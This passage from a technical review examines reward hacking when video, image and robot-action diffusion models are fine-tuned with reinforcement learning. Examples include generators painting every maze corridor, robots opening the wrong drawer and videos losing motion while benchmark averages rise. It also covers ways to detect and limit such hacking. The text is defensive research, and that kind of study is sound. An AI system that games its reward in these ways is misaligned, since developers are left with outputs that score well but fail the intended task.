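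The two checks also used different criteria. Under the judge's instructions, an answer that only lists detected objects does not count as grounded in the image, but the keyword formula rewards such lists. The experiment is therefore better evidence against a crude rule than for judge models in general. It still contradicts the idea that a rule is always safer than a model. A rule applied to words or pixels is useful only to the extent that they indicate what the developer wants to know.

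### Conditions for a safe verifiable reward

These cases suggest four conditions. The rule should cover everything that matters, the instrument should measure the generator's own outputs accurately, the reward should depend on the process as well as the end state, and something should protect the qualities that the rule leaves out. The table applies these conditions to the image and video experiments, except the second, because none of these studies separately tested its instrument on outputs from the trained generator.

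| Case | Rule covers the aim | Process checked | Rest protected | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VideoRLVR mazes without KL penalty | No | No | No | Every corridor painted |
| VideoRLVR mazes with KL penalty | No | No | Yes | Precision rose slightly |
| Flow-GRPO objects and text without KL penalty | No | Does not apply | No | Image quality fell |
| Flow-GRPO objects and text with KL penalty | No | Does not apply | Yes | Quality scores held steady |
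| Wan-R1 on 3D mazes | Mostly | Yes | Yes | Fidelity held steady |
| Wan-R1 on Sokoban | No | Ball only | Weakly | Fidelity fell by 21 points |

The KL penalty made the difference between the good and bad runs in VideoRLVR and Flow-GRPO. The rules had the same gaps in both, so complete coverage doesn't explain the successes. For most videos, nobody can write rules that cover everything that makes a clip look right. A more realistic aim is a rule strict enough that the easiest way to satisfy it is to do the task. Matching a known path comes close to this for mazes, which would explain why Wan-R1's exact-match score held up without a KL penalty. Liu and colleagues did not report fidelity for that run, so the rest of the picture may still have suffered.

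Wan-R1 uses the same reward formula for 3D mazes and Sokoban, but the formula covers Sokoban less well because the tracker follows only the ball. The ball's path is the whole solution to a 3D maze, while a Sokoban solution also depends on the box, which can melt, jump or stay behind even when the ball follows the right path. Only the fidelity term could penalize these errors, and it treats the box as a small part of the picture, if it includes the box at all.

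Whether the process needs checking depends on the task. A picture of four cats has no process to check. In Sokoban, the final frame can look perfect after an illegal jump, so Zhu and colleagues check the moves in every frame, although their reward drops very little for a single illegal move. Checking either the last frame or every frame could catch a painted maze, because the last frame would have too many painted cells and the path would not have grown one cell at a time from the start.

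The condition on the instrument has the least evidence. Flow-GRPO used GenEval's detector both to train and to test its image generator, and its text reward was also its measure of text accuracy. If the generator had learned to make images that these instruments wrongly score as correct, both the reward and the test score would have risen. Wan-R1's tracker has a simpler fault. It reuses the last known position when it loses the ball, so it still records a perfect path for a ball that vanishes just after reaching the goal. Accuracy on ordinary images is not enough to rule out such faults, because training can move the generator towards the outputs that the instrument misreads.

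A fidelity term also protects against hacking only if its weight is large enough. In Sokoban, the reward gave fidelity a weight of 0.2. With the other weights unchanged, it would have had to exceed about 0.44 for the loss of fidelity to cancel the gains in exact match and precision. A gate that gives no credit for the path when fidelity is below a set level would prevent the generator from trading fidelity for a better path score. The SFT model's fidelity of 94.1% suggests that most of its clips could pass such a gate.

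## How can one tell that a run is being hacked?

The reward curve cannot reveal hacking, so developers rely on other checks, two of which are common. Before training, they test whether the reward model scores successes above failures. During training, they measure whether the success rate rises. In their *CriticHack* experiments, Luo and colleagues found a kind of hacking that passes both checks.

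The diffusion models fine-tuned in that study generate robot actions, not video. Like video generators, they start from noise, but they output a short series of arm movements. A simulator computes the effects of those movements and records where every object ends up, which gives a measure of success that doesn't depend on the reward model. A generated clip has no such record, so this kind of hacking is much easier to measure in a simulated robot.

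### The wrong drawer

In the main task, the robot had to open the middle drawer of a cabinet by at least 54 mm. The upper drawer was already partly open. An attempt counted as a wrong-object failure if the robot failed the task and pulled the upper drawer more than 20 mm further out. Before reinforcement learning, 88 of the model's 512 test attempts succeeded, 72 were wrong-object failures and 352 failed in some other way.

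Some runs used Robometer, a learned reward model that takes eight frames and the instruction and returns the probability of success. Others used the simulator's completion signal, which measures how far the middle drawer opened. Both groups had the same starting model, optimiser and budget of 40 rounds with 126 attempts each. A second reward model, RoboReward-8B, served as a further test. The table gives changes in percentage points with 95% intervals.

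| Reward | Runs | Success | Wrong-object failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robometer | 5 | +10.2 ± 3.4 | +10.9 ± 3.6 |
| RoboReward-8B | 3 | +5.9 ± 4.7 | +11.6 (−3.6, +3.8) |
| Completion signal | 5 | +13.9 ± 4.4 | +1.6 ± 3.6 |

Training with Robometer produced 9.2 points more wrong-object failures than training with the completion signal, with an interval of ±3.8. Each of the five Robometer runs raised these failures by at least 9.2 points, while no completion run raised them by more than 4.1. Three further runs with each reward showed the same pattern. These repeated runs are firmer evidence than Wan-R1's single set of results per reward.

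The effect also appeared on a physical robot arm, which ran the trained models without further tuning. In 120 trials per model, the robot opened the wrong drawer 8.3% of the time before reinforcement learning, 10.0% after training on the completion signal and 24.2% after training on Robometer. The interval for the difference between the two rewards runs from about 4 to 25 percentage points, so training on Robometer clearly led to more of these errors, though how many more is uncertain.

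### Why both checks passed

A common measure of a reward model's accuracy is the AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen success scores higher than a randomly chosen failure, with ties counted as half. A value of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. On the starting model's attempts, Robometer had an AUROC of 0.850 overall, but only 0.539 against wrong-object failures alone.

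The overall figure is a weighted average over the two kinds of failure:

AUROC = λ · AUROC(wrong-object) + (1 − λ) · AUROC(other)

Here λ is the share of failures that are wrong-object failures, 72 out of 424, or 0.17. Robometer's AUROC against the other failures was 0.914, so

0.17 · 0.539 + 0.83 · 0.914 = 0.85

Robometer's overall AUROC depends little on how it scores wrong-object failures. It would still have been 0.76 if Robometer had scored every such failure above every success, and 0.93 if it had scored every one below every success. In a second study with a different starting model, Robometer usually scored wrong-object failures above successes (AUROC 0.372), but its overall AUROC was still 0.813.

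The success rate rose because, under the growth rule described earlier, an outcome at first becomes more common if it scores above its alternatives. Robometer gave successes an average score of 0.64 and wrong-object failures 0.61, while the average over all attempts was 0.32. Both outcomes therefore replaced attempts in which the robot achieved little. In the second study, Luo and colleagues compared the same test attempts before and after training. Of the attempts that had failed in some other way, 302 became successes and 189 became wrong-object failures. The success rate does not reflect the change in those 189 attempts, because they were failures both before and after training.

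Luo and colleagues traced the error to the way Robometer uses the instruction. They rescored stored attempts with different instructions. "Pick up the cup" brought every score close to zero, so its scores evidently depend on the kind of task. But when the instruction named the top drawer, attempts that opened the middle drawer averaged 0.75, higher than the 0.60 for attempts that opened the top one. A developer can run the same test on a video reward model by changing one word of the prompt and rescoring the same clips.

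### A check before training

The growth rule needs only samples from the untrained model, so a developer can apply it in advance:

1. Run the starting model on the test tasks.
2. Label each attempt as a success, a wrong-object failure or another failure.
3. Score every attempt with the reward model.
4. Compare the average score of the wrong-object failures with that of the attempts they could replace. If it is higher, expect training to make them more common.

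This took 120 to 512 attempts, compared with 5,040 for one training run. Without a simulator, a person can watch the attempts and label them.

Luo and colleagues applied the check to nine studies. Four involved a second task, in which the robot had to place a red cube on a block and ignore a decoy cube. The starting model mostly chose a cube by its position, so it could stack the decoy instead of the target, and the check compared those two outcomes. Robometer gave higher scores when the cube came from the second position, whether it was the target or the decoy. The table shows the percentage of wrong-object failures before and after training. "Re-rendered" refers to a repaired reward.

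| Task and reward | Increase predicted? | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drawer, Robometer | Yes, after training | 14 | 25 |
| Drawer, RoboReward-8B | Yes | 14 | 26 |
| Drawer, Robometer's published training recipe | Yes | 14 | 25 |
| Drawer, second starting model, Robometer | Yes, after training | 17 | 20 |
| Drawer, re-rendered Robometer | No | 14 | 16 |
| Stacking, decoy in second position | Yes | 20 | 69 |
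| Stacking, decoy in first position | No | 18 | 0 |
| Stacking, decoys of two colours | No | 18 | 0 |
| Stacking, decoy in second position, re-rendered | No | 20 | 0 |

All nine predictions were right, and Luo and colleagues made seven of them before training. The record is impressive, but the predictions cover two tasks and mostly one reward model, so they are not nine independent tests.

The check also requires the developer to know which other outcomes each outcome can replace. With the decoy in the first position, wrong stacks scored 0.52 on average, compared with 0.73 for correct stacks and 0.34 for all attempts. Comparing wrong stacks with all attempts, as was done for the drawer, would therefore have given a false alarm.

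More seriously, the check only works if someone has thought of the failure beforehand. If Luo and colleagues had put all failed drawer attempts in one category, that category's average score would have been about 0.25, below the overall average of 0.32, and the check would have given no warning.

The procedure is not specific to robots. In the Wan-R1 study, the ball tracker could have supplied the labels for testing the judge model. Without any training, the developer could then have compared the judge's average score for smooth but wrong paths with its average score for all the SFT model's clips.

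### Taking away the credit for the wrong object

When the check gives a warning, the reward has to change. Luo and colleagues found a way to repair it without labels. After each attempt, a program returns every object that the instruction doesn't name to its starting position, renders the eight frames again and gives them to Robometer. If the robot opened the upper drawer instead of the middle one, the new frames show both drawers shut.

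The average score for wrong-object failures fell from 0.61 to 0.19, while the average for successes barely changed. Three training runs with this reward raised drawer success by 14.1 points and changed wrong-object failures by 1.9 ± 3.7, similar to the results with the completion signal. In the stacking task, success rose from 19% to 82%, and the models never stacked the decoy. On the physical robot, wrong-object failures occurred in 10.8% of trials, less than half the rate after ordinary Robometer training.

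Two controls help explain the result. The first rendered the frames again without moving anything back. This did not help, and wrong-object failures rose from 72 to 133 of 512 attempts. The second gave no reward whenever another object had moved more than 1 mm. Successful attempts nearly always nudged a neighbouring drawer, so 85 of the original 88 successes would have earned no reward, and training reduced successes from 88 to 25.

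A video generator has no stored scene to reset, so this repair works only where a simulator renders the frames. Developers of video generators have to rely more on monitoring runs for signs of hacking, and no available signal catches every case.

### Benchmarks that the reward does not include

The most common safeguard is a benchmark that is not used in training. *RewardVerse* (2026) reports a case where this worked. Training Wan2.2 with GRPO on VideoReward's visual-quality score raised VBench's measure of image quality from 0.640 to 0.648. But the model's score for showing the requested human action fell from 0.900 to 0.800, and a combined score for following the prompt fell from 0.428 to 0.392. The drop in human action may be less meaningful than it looks, since those scores could come from as few as 20 clips, in which case they would differ by two clips.

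A held-out benchmark can also give misleading results. Su and colleagues ran a version of their training that kept updating the reward model but omitted the term that keeps the generated clips' features close to those of real clips. They tracked six VBench measures and their average.

| Measure | Original generator | Step 300 | Step 750 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dynamic degree | 68.06 | 89.67 | 19.44 |
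| Imaging quality | 67.91 | 63.75 | 62.10 |
| Aesthetic quality | 60.34 | 59.56 | 64.03 |
| Subject consistency | 96.35 | 95.59 | 97.50 |
| Background consistency | 97.00 | 96.11 | 98.30 |
| Motion smoothness | 98.66 | 96.89 | 99.15 |
| Average | 81.38 | 83.60 | 73.42 |

At step 300, the average of the six measures was more than two points above the original generator's, but only because dynamic degree had risen. The other five measures had fallen. A developer watching only the average would have thought the run was improving, but the videos then lost most of their motion.

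By step 750 the average did show the collapse, but only because it included dynamic degree. The average of the other five measures rose slightly, from 84.05 to 84.22, and four of the five were above their original values. On a benchmark without a measure of motion, the collapsed generator would have scored slightly higher than the original.

The decline can also be fast. In a run with a higher learning rate, the average fell from 81.02 at step 400 to 71.88 at step 450, so a developer who tested every few hundred steps could have missed the drop as it happened.

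As with VideoDPO, an overall score can hide a loss of motion even when nothing collapses. In *Scaling Reinforcement Learning for Diffusion Models via Velocity Matching* (2026), three related methods gave an image-to-video generator similar overall VBench scores, but only one raised dynamic degree above the original's. *WorldJen* (2026), which presents a competing benchmark, found that six video generators differed by less than 3 points on most individual VBench measures because their scores were already near the maximum, so a small fall on such a measure may matter more than its size suggests.

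The benchmark should also resemble the training task. According to *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), some hacked language models lost little on Arena-Hard, a general test, even though hacking hurt their performance on the kind of task they had trained on.

A benchmark that shares a network with the reward provides weak evidence, as with GenEval's detector in Flow-GRPO. *Distribution-Based Regularization for Reward Fine-Tuning Diffusion and Flow Models* (2026) therefore ignores any measure whose image encoder is the same as the reward's or closely related to it. It also compares image generators at the same reward level. Hacking gets worse as training goes on, so a method could otherwise look safer only because it had raised the reward less.

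### Motion

Dynamic degree is the obvious guard against still clips, but jerky or impossible movement raises it too.

The reward model may also fail to detect such faults. *IsoVRBench* (Li, He and colleagues, 2026) tests this with pairs of clips that differ in one respect. One set pairs a clip with a version cut into six segments and shuffled, so both contain exactly the same frames. People preferred the original in every pair they judged. VideoReward, the best of nine reward models, scored the original higher in 60.8% of pairs, and six of the nine did no better than chance. When the altered clip stuttered because some frames repeated, VideoReward scored the original higher in 71.6% of pairs, while people preferred it in 93%.

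Showing the models more frames helped only a little with the shuffled clips. VideoReward reached 66.1% at best, and GPT-4.1, which the researchers prompted as a judge, got worse. A reward model's rank on five published benchmarks did not predict how well it detected the shuffling, so developers have to test for this directly. They only need to shuffle a few hundred of their own generator's clips and check whether the reward model, and any measure they use for monitoring, score the originals higher. No published run appears to have drifted towards disordered motion, but with most of these reward models, neither the reward nor dynamic degree would reveal it.

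### Signals from the training run itself

Some signals take almost no extra computation because training already produces the numbers, such as the gap between the reward model's scores for generated and real clips. In the frozen-reward run by Su and colleagues, this gap roughly doubled as motion disappeared, but it could also widen if a generator really improves. The gap also stops being independent evidence once training controls it. The objective in CoRe, their own method, stops pushing a clip's score up when it reaches that of a matching real clip, so one would expect a gap near zero whether or not the clips are good.

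Another quantity to watch is the variance of rewards within each group. As it shrinks, GRPO increasingly amplifies small errors in the reward. *Rethinking Reward Signals in Video GRPO* (2025) reports that parts of a combined reward stop distinguishing between clips during training and then add noise to the comparison, which is a reason to record each part separately. But low variance has several causes. The variance is zero whether every maze in a group is solved correctly or every maze is fully painted. A coarse reward model can also produce low variance from the start. In the IsoVRBench test, the reward model LiFT gave both clips the same score in 61% of pairs.

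Developers also often track the KL divergence from the reference model, which measures how far the model has moved but not in which direction. In the drawer task, the Robometer runs ended at an average divergence of 2.46 per decision and the completion runs at 2.33, with overlapping ranges. Yet only the Robometer runs had learned to open the wrong drawer more often.

### Comparisons by people

People comparing clips can notice faults that no one thought to measure. They should not know which generator made each clip. Including pairs of identical clips also helps, as a check that raters don't invent differences. When Li and colleagues did this, the raters called all 64 such pairs ties.

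They also trained the same Wan generator with three different reward models and had people compare the results. Two of the reward models learned from altered clips like those in the benchmark.

| Reward model | VBench-2.0 score | Human comparisons won (%) |
|---|---|---|
| VideoReward | 49.0 | 43.3 |
| Trained on altered clips only | 49.8 | 55.4 |
| VideoReward, trained further on altered clips | 51.5 | 51.2 |

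The benchmark and the raters agreed on the worst generator but put different ones first. However, the raters' preference between the top two is uncertain, because a difference of 4.2 points over 720 comparisons in total is only about one standard error. Human comparisons are expensive, so many studies will be too small to reliably detect a difference of this size.

Raters also find it hard to judge one quality at a time. When Li and colleagues regenerated only the motion between some frames of a clip, raters asked about visual quality preferred the original in 17 of the 20 pairs where they had a preference. In 17 comparisons of single frames from such pairs, they never preferred the original, so the motion had evidently influenced their judgment of visual quality. Raters who see one pair at a time also can't tell when a generator has started making nearly the same clip for every prompt.

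Looking through samples takes less work, and it let Zhu and colleagues show a maze with every corridor painted. The choice of samples matters, though. In the second drawer study, the starting model and the trained ones made nearly 21,000 attempts. Wrong-object failures made up 17% of all attempts, but 13 of the 16 that Robometer scored highest. A developer who watched only those 16 would have found the problem.

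It is hard to judge how common a fault is from a few clips. In 20 random attempts at the drawer, one would expect about three wrong-object failures before Robometer training and five after it, a difference that chance could easily produce or hide. After finding a fault in the highest-scoring clips, the developer still has to count how often it appears in a few hundred random clips from before and after training to tell whether the run is making it more common.

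## What makes a learned reward harder to exploit?

Monitoring can reveal hacking but doesn't fix the reward. No rule can measure whether a clip is beautiful or fits an open-ended prompt, so developers have to keep a learned reward for these qualities and make its errors rarer or harder to exploit during training.

### Larger reward models

*RewardDance* (Wu, Gao et al., 2025) describes reward models that ByteDance used to train its image generator Seedream 3.0 and its video generator Seedance 1.0. Each is a vision-language model that receives two outputs for the same prompt, along with instructions on what to compare, and judges whether the second is better. The reward is the probability that the model answers "yes". One of the two outputs is a reference, which the reward model picked earlier as the best of several attempts by the supervised fine-tuned (SFT) model. Training then passes the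 reward's gradient back into the generator.

The researchers built reward models of five sizes. The table shows how often each one matched human judgments on image pairs from outside datasets, and how the generators scored after training. For the image score, people checked whether each image contained what the prompt described. The video score is the percentage of comparisons in which people preferred the trained generator's clip, minus the percentage in which they preferred the SFT model's.

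| Reward model (billion parameters) | Agreement with people (%) | Seedream image score | Seedance video score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 74.1 | – |
| 1 | 69.1 | 74.9 | +28 |
| 2 | 69.6 | 75.3 | +32 |
| 4 | 71.9 | 79.5 | +41 |
| 8 | 71.9 | 81.6 | +45 |
| 26 | 80.9 | 84.8 | +49 |

Both generators improved with every increase in the reward model's size. The form of the reward mattered much less. An 8-billion-parameter reward model raised Seedream's score to 80.7 when it rated each image separately, the usual method, and to 81.6 when it compared images. Teaching the reward model to explain its answers helped more, raising the score to 83.6.

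Wu and colleagues also claim that their large reward models resist hacking. Late in training, rewards from the smallest models barely varied, while those from the 26-billion-parameter model still varied widely. They interpret low variance as a sign that the generator has settled on uniform, high-scoring outputs, and describe the high variance as proof of resistance.

This evidence is indirect, because the variance depends on the reward model as well as the clips. A probability with mean m cannot have a standard deviation above √(m(1 − m)), which is 0.5 when the mean is 0.5 but only 0.14 when it is 0.98. A lenient reward model that gives nearly every decent clip 0.98 produces low variance even if the clips are diverse. Variance can also be high for almost identical clips if the reward model scores them erratically. The researchers also measured variance over windows of 1,000 training iterations,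 which presumably mix many prompts. A generator that always made the same clip for a given prompt could still receive widely varying rewards, because some prompts are harder than others.

Human ratings from several points in each run would be more direct evidence, since hacking would appear as a rising reward with flat or falling ratings. The ratings in the table show that larger reward models led to better generators. That fits the claim about hacking, as does Gao and colleagues' finding that larger proxies suffer less from over-optimisation. But the ratings would look much the same if the larger reward models were more accurate from the start.

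The video ratings also covered only how well clips matched their prompts, so a generator that had learned to make stiller clips could have earned the same scores. Wu and colleagues leave motion and aesthetics to future work. ByteDance ran the evaluation on its own set of 300 prompts.

#### Accuracy and resistance

A reward model that agrees with people more often does not always withstand more training. In *RewardDance*, the 4-billion-parameter reward model was less accurate than the 2-billion one on held-out pairs from the models' own data (65.4% compared with 69.4%), but training with it produced a much better image generator.

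Su and colleagues found a similar mismatch while designing their latent reward model, which uses features from inside the video generator's network. They built versions that used features from four depths, then counted how many generator updates they could run with each version before dynamic degree fell below 30%. They also measured how closely each version's scores followed VBench's imaging quality on generated clips.

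| Network block | Updates before motion collapsed | Correlation with imaging quality | Accuracy on held-out pairs (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 850 | 0.54 | 76.4 |
| 12 | 510 | 0.43 | 74.1 |
| 4 | 420 | 0.41 | 68.2 |
| 16 | 290 | 0.37 | 71.6 |

The version that read from block 16 was more accurate than the one that read from block 4 but failed sooner. Ranking the four versions by their correlation with imaging quality matches the order in which they failed, perhaps because that correlation is measured on generated clips, which the reward model has to score during training. Four versions are too few to establish a rule. Motion eventually collapsed with all of them, so choosing the best version only delayed the collapse.

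### Specific questions instead of one score

When a reward is a single score, a gain in one quality can hide a loss in another. *Diffusion-DRF* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) therefore splits the judgment into three questions, about the match to the prompt, physical plausibility and visual quality. The judge is a frozen Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the same model that judged mazes in the Wan-R1 study. A language model first breaks the prompt into objects, people, actions and relations, and writes these into the questions. For the physics and visual quality questions, the judge also receives a real video with the same caption.

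Each question has a prepared answer, which consists of "yes" or "no" and an explanation of about 50 tokens. Training changes the generator so that the judge becomes more likely to give that answer:

loss = −Σ log p(each token of the prepared answer)

If the judge gives the correct answer, "yes", a probability of 0.6, that token adds 0.51 to the loss. At 0.9 it adds only 0.11. The explanation also adds to the loss, so the clip must also lead the judge to give a high probability to a statement such as "there are two dogs". The gradient passes back through the judge, the decoder and the last few denoising steps to the generator's weights.

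Wang and colleagues used direct gradients to train Wan2.1-1.3B with this reward and with three simpler ones. They tested the resulting models on VBench-2.0, which is newer than VBench and covers more demanding qualities.

| Reward | Overall | Creativity | Human fidelity | Physics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 53.0 | 53.8 | 80.7 | 48.4 |
| PickScore | 49.6 | 36.0 | 81.9 | 51.1 |
| VideoReward | 53.6 | 49.6 | 81.4 | 54.3 |
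| "Does this video match the prompt?" | 53.7 | 52.7 | 78.6 | 55.6 |
| Three questions with explanations | 55.4 | 54.6 | 80.5 | 56.9 |

These figures come from each run's best checkpoint, so they don't show what happened with more training. With PickScore, the overall score soon dropped well below the original generator's. With VideoReward and with the single question, it rose at first and then declined. It stayed above the original throughout only with the three questions. Because the runs used the same generator and used gradients in the same way, these training curves are better evidence of resistance to hacking than the best-checkpoint scores, although they show only one run per reward.

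The next table shows what happened when the researchers left out some of the questions.

| Questions about | Overall | Human fidelity | Physics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Match to prompt | 52.2 | 74.9 | 55.6 |
| Match and physics | 53.6 | 75.6 | 55.8 |
| Match and visual quality | 53.9 | 79.0 | 54.7 |
| All three | 55.4 | 80.5 | 56.9 |

Used alone, the detailed question about the prompt did worse than the simple one-line question and left the generator's overall score below its original level. More detail therefore doesn't make a reward safer if all of it concerns the same quality. Adding the question about visual quality recovered most of the lost human fidelity, which suggests that the benefit comes from covering more of the qualities that matter.

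It is unclear whether the explanations help. A version without them has the same results as "match and physics" on every measure, so one of the two rows probably contains a copying error. Wang and colleagues write that longer, step-by-step explanations can improve performance further, but in their own results the overall score is lower with them (54.3 compared with 55.4).

People also compared clips from the trained and original generators on 200 prompts. They preferred the trained generator's clip 29% of the time and the original's 17% of the time, and called the rest ties. With one judgment per prompt, that is 58 wins to 34, a gap that would rarely occur by chance. But the raters judged only how well the clips matched the prompt, and they didn't compare this reward with the simpler ones.

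#### Do direct gradients make exploitation easier?

Training with gradients through a scorer can exploit its errors more directly than GRPO can. Here, some of the resulting changes to a clip will correct a visible mistake, but others may make the prepared answer more likely without improving anything a person can see.

Wang and colleagues offer some evidence that their gradients locate real mistakes. In one clip where a turtle's shell had the wrong colour, the gradient from the three questions was strongest on the shell, while VideoReward's was spread over the picture. The examples are encouraging, but they are a small selection. Each also shows the direction of only one update, while exploitation may build up over hundreds.

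The judge receives only 10 of a clip's 49 frames, but the others are less likely to deteriorate than this might suggest. Modern video encoders compress time as well as space, as Li and colleagues explain in their survey of video generators. A change to the latent therefore usually affects several neighbouring frames at once.

The experiments with direct gradients had very different outcomes. PickScore damaged the generator early, and the unanchored latent reward in the CoRe study reached its maximum within about 20 updates. *RewardDance* and *Diffusion-DRF* also used gradients, but people preferred the resulting clips. Gradients probably speed up the exploitation of a weak reward without making it inevitable. None of these studies compared gradients with GRPO on the same generator and reward. Such a test could apply the three questions to both methods and compare human ratings when the two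 runs reached equal reward.

### Retraining the reward model

A frozen reward model becomes less reliable as the generator moves away from the clips it learned from. CoRe, the method Su and colleagues propose, keeps updating the reward model on the generator's latest output. Each round has two steps:

1. With the generator frozen, update the reward model's final layers ten times, using newly generated clips each time.
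2. With the reward model frozen, update the generator once.

The reward model learns from three kinds of clip for each prompt. One is generated, one is a good real video and one is a poor real video, for example one with hardly any motion or with unstable motion. If g, r and q are their scores in that order, the loss is

loss = log(1 + e^(g − r)) + 0.5 · log(1 + e^(q − r))

Both terms are Bradley–Terry losses that fall as the good real video outscores the other two clips by a wider margin. With only the first term, the reward model could succeed by detecting harmless traces of the generation process, and training would then push the generator to remove those traces instead of making better videos. Poor real videos have no such traces, so the second term requires the reward model to learn something about quality. This reasoning is sound, but the study did not test it with a run that left out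 the poor videos.

The generator's objective has three parts. The first pushes a clip's score towards that of a good real video for the same prompt, and stops once the scores match. The second pulls the clip's features towards that video's. The third is the ordinary flow-matching loss on real videos.

Retraining alone did not prevent hacking, since clips from the runs without the feature term, described earlier, still lost most of their motion. Those runs used a fixed target score of 0.9, but the reward model gave both real and generated clips only about 0.55, so the generator never reached the target and every update pushed it toward a higher score. When the target was a real video's score instead, the generator had already reached it in 44% of updates.

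To separate these effects, Su and colleagues trained several versions from the same starting checkpoint. The last column averages six VBench measures.

| Generator objective | Step | Dynamic degree | Imaging quality | Subject consistency | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original generator | – | 68.1 | 67.9 | 96.4 | 81.4 |
| Fixed target | 500 | 56.9 | 64.1 | 96.7 | 79.1 |
| Real video's score as target | 500 | 69.4 | 65.9 | 95.9 | 80.8 |
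| Same, with feature term at weight 0.05 | 600 | 81.9 | 61.2 | 91.4 | 81.0 |
| Same, with feature term at weight 0.03 | 600 | 84.7 | 61.5 | 91.2 | 81.4 |
| CoRe, main result | 600 | 86.7 | 64.4 | 92.9 | 84.1 |

Changing the target stopped the loss of motion. Adding the feature term then increased motion but reduced picture quality and consistency. Some of that difference may come from longer training, since the versions with the feature term ran to step 600.

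The main result does not appear in the paper's list of all runs. The two most similar runs in that list average about three points lower, no better than the original generator. The evidence that CoRe avoids collapse is therefore stronger than the evidence that it improves the videos.

The ablations also give more support to the anchors than to the retraining. According to Su and colleagues, the feature term makes the generator copy the camera and object movement of the real video, so the extra motion doesn't show that the reward model had learned to reward motion. The ablations don't include a frozen reward model with the same relative target and feature term. If a generator gains nothing by outscoring real videos, training does little to encourage it to exploit the reward model, even if the reward model is never retrained.

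Preference data chosen for motion did not preserve motion either. The researchers took one fixed-target run at step 300, when dynamic degree was about 90, and continued training on VisionReward pairs that people had labelled for motion. By step 400, dynamic degree had fallen to 47, compared with 78 when training continued on the original VideoDPO pairs. One run of each kind is too little evidence to conclude that the motion labels made the decline worse.

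CoRe takes little compute, about two hours on four GPUs. So far, only its developers have tested it, on one small generator and with automatic benchmarks instead of human raters.

### Adding a measured term

A developer who knows which quality a learned reward doesn't capture can measure that quality separately and add it to the reward. Hong and colleagues did this for deformities in images. *Scaling Reinforcement Learning for Diffusion Models via Velocity Matching* does it for motion. The paper studies a training method that weights the ordinary flow-matching loss by each clip's reward, and it reports training Wan2.1-1.3B with three combinations of rewards. HPSv3 is a newer version of the preference model HPS.

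| Training reward | Dynamic degree | VBench overall |
|---|---|---|
| None | 54.2 | 76.0 |
| VideoReward's text, motion and visual scores | 2.8 | 71.0 |
| VideoReward's text and motion scores, HPSv3 | 5.6 | 80.4 |
| Same, with an optical-flow reward | 75.0 | 84.1 |

The dynamic-degree figures are consistent with a test set of 72 clips, of which 39 had substantial motion before training. After training on VideoReward's three scores, only two did. The motion score evidently did not prevent this loss, probably because it measures how good the movement looks rather than how much there is. Replacing the visual score with HPSv3 raised the overall result above the original model's, but almost all the clips remained still.

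The added reward uses the optical-flow network RAFT on eight pairs of consecutive frames. For each pair, m is the average movement of the fastest 5% of pixels, and

motion reward = average of min(m/τ, 1)

The threshold τ is 6 pixels for every 256 pixels of the frame's shorter side, or 11.25 pixels for these clips. If the fastest pixels move 4.5 pixels between frames, the reward is 0.4, and it reaches its maximum of 1 at the threshold. Because only the fastest pixels count, a small bird crossing a still sky can score as high as a sweeping camera movement.

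The recovery is less impressive than it looks, because dynamic degree and the motion reward both depend on optical flow, so the generator was trained on something close to the measure used to test it. A shaking camera or a shimmering texture could also earn the motion reward. The other VBench measures show little sign of this. Motion smoothness stayed at about 98, and the score for absence of flicker fell from 99.0 to 97.3. But both measures are near their maximum, so a small drop could matter.

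The size of the gain also depends on the baseline. Users normally run Wan with classifier-free guidance, which strengthens the prompt's influence but requires extra computation. The trained generator runs without it, as did the original in the table. With guidance, the original scores 83.1 overall and 65.3 for dynamic degree, so the trained model's overall lead shrinks to one point. The guided original also scores higher than the trained model on the combined measure of following the prompt (80.6 compared with 76.3) and on showing the requested colours (91.4 compared with 75.9).

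Two changes made the motion reward for the image-to-video generator SkyReels harder to exploit. The first subtracts the median movement in each frame pair, which removes much of the effect of camera motion. The second stops rewarding violent movement. The reward rises from 0 at 3 pixels of remaining movement to 1 at 5 pixels, then falls back to 0 at 8 pixels.

Even this reward did not always prevent a loss of motion. The three related training methods mentioned earlier all used it on SkyReels. One ended with a higher dynamic degree than the original generator without guidance (72.4 compared with 64.6), but the other two ended lower, at 51.2 and 47.6.

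A measured term can also have too little influence. If preference scores within a group have a standard deviation of 0.5 and motion rewards one of 0.05, their sum mostly follows the preference scores. The survey of GRPO by Liu and colleagues describes a remedy called Multi-GRPO, which calculates a separate advantage for each reward and then adds them with chosen weights:

advantage = w₁ · advantage₁ + w₂ · advantage₂ + …

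In this example, equal weights would give motion as much influence as preference. But when all the clips move about equally, dividing by the standard deviation also enlarges measurement errors. The same happens with near ties in any other score.

The velocity-matching study also put its rewards on a common scale in a later, higher-resolution run of SkyReels, and it halved the weight of VideoReward's motion score in that run. Dynamic degree was 49.2 after training, compared with 38.6 for the original model with guidance and 54.1 without it. Training started from the model without guidance, so the clips still lost some motion.

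## Which training settings limit hacking and instability?

Even a good reward has errors, so developers also limit how far training can exploit these errors. A KL penalty changes which mix of clips scores best on the whole objective, because a kind of clip that the reference model rarely makes needs a much higher reward to become common. The learning rate, the limit on each update and the number of clips per group mostly affect how fast and how smoothly training approaches that mix. If the mix consists of hacked clips, adjusting these settings can delay the damage, but a long enough run will still produce them.

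### The strength of the KL penalty

Liu and colleagues trained Wan-R1 on mazes with different penalty weights. The results are percentages.

| Penalty weight β | Exact match | Success rate | Extra path length |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 62.5 | 75.0 | 6.7 |
| 0.04 (default) | 61.1 | 75.0 | 5.2 |
| 0.1 | 66.7 | 75.0 | 3.7 |

If the test set has 72 mazes, as the figures suggest, the three models solved 45, 44 and 48 of them exactly, and differences this small could be due to chance. Liu and colleagues take the steady fall in extra path length as a sign that the penalty discourages degenerate solutions, but they trained only one model at each weight. The path reward is strict, so there may have been little for the penalty to prevent. With VideoRLVR's looser maze reward, the generator painted every corridor when β was 0.

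Values of β from different projects are hard to compare, partly because some developers, including Zhu and colleagues, average the penalty over the latent. This average can be small even when the clip as a whole has changed a lot. For example, if training shifts the mean of every number in a latent by 1% of a standard deviation, the average divergence is only 0.00005, but the total over a million numbers is 50.

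### Forward and reverse KL

The KL divergence between two models depends on which one supplies the samples. With p₀ for the reference model and p for the trained one, the two versions are

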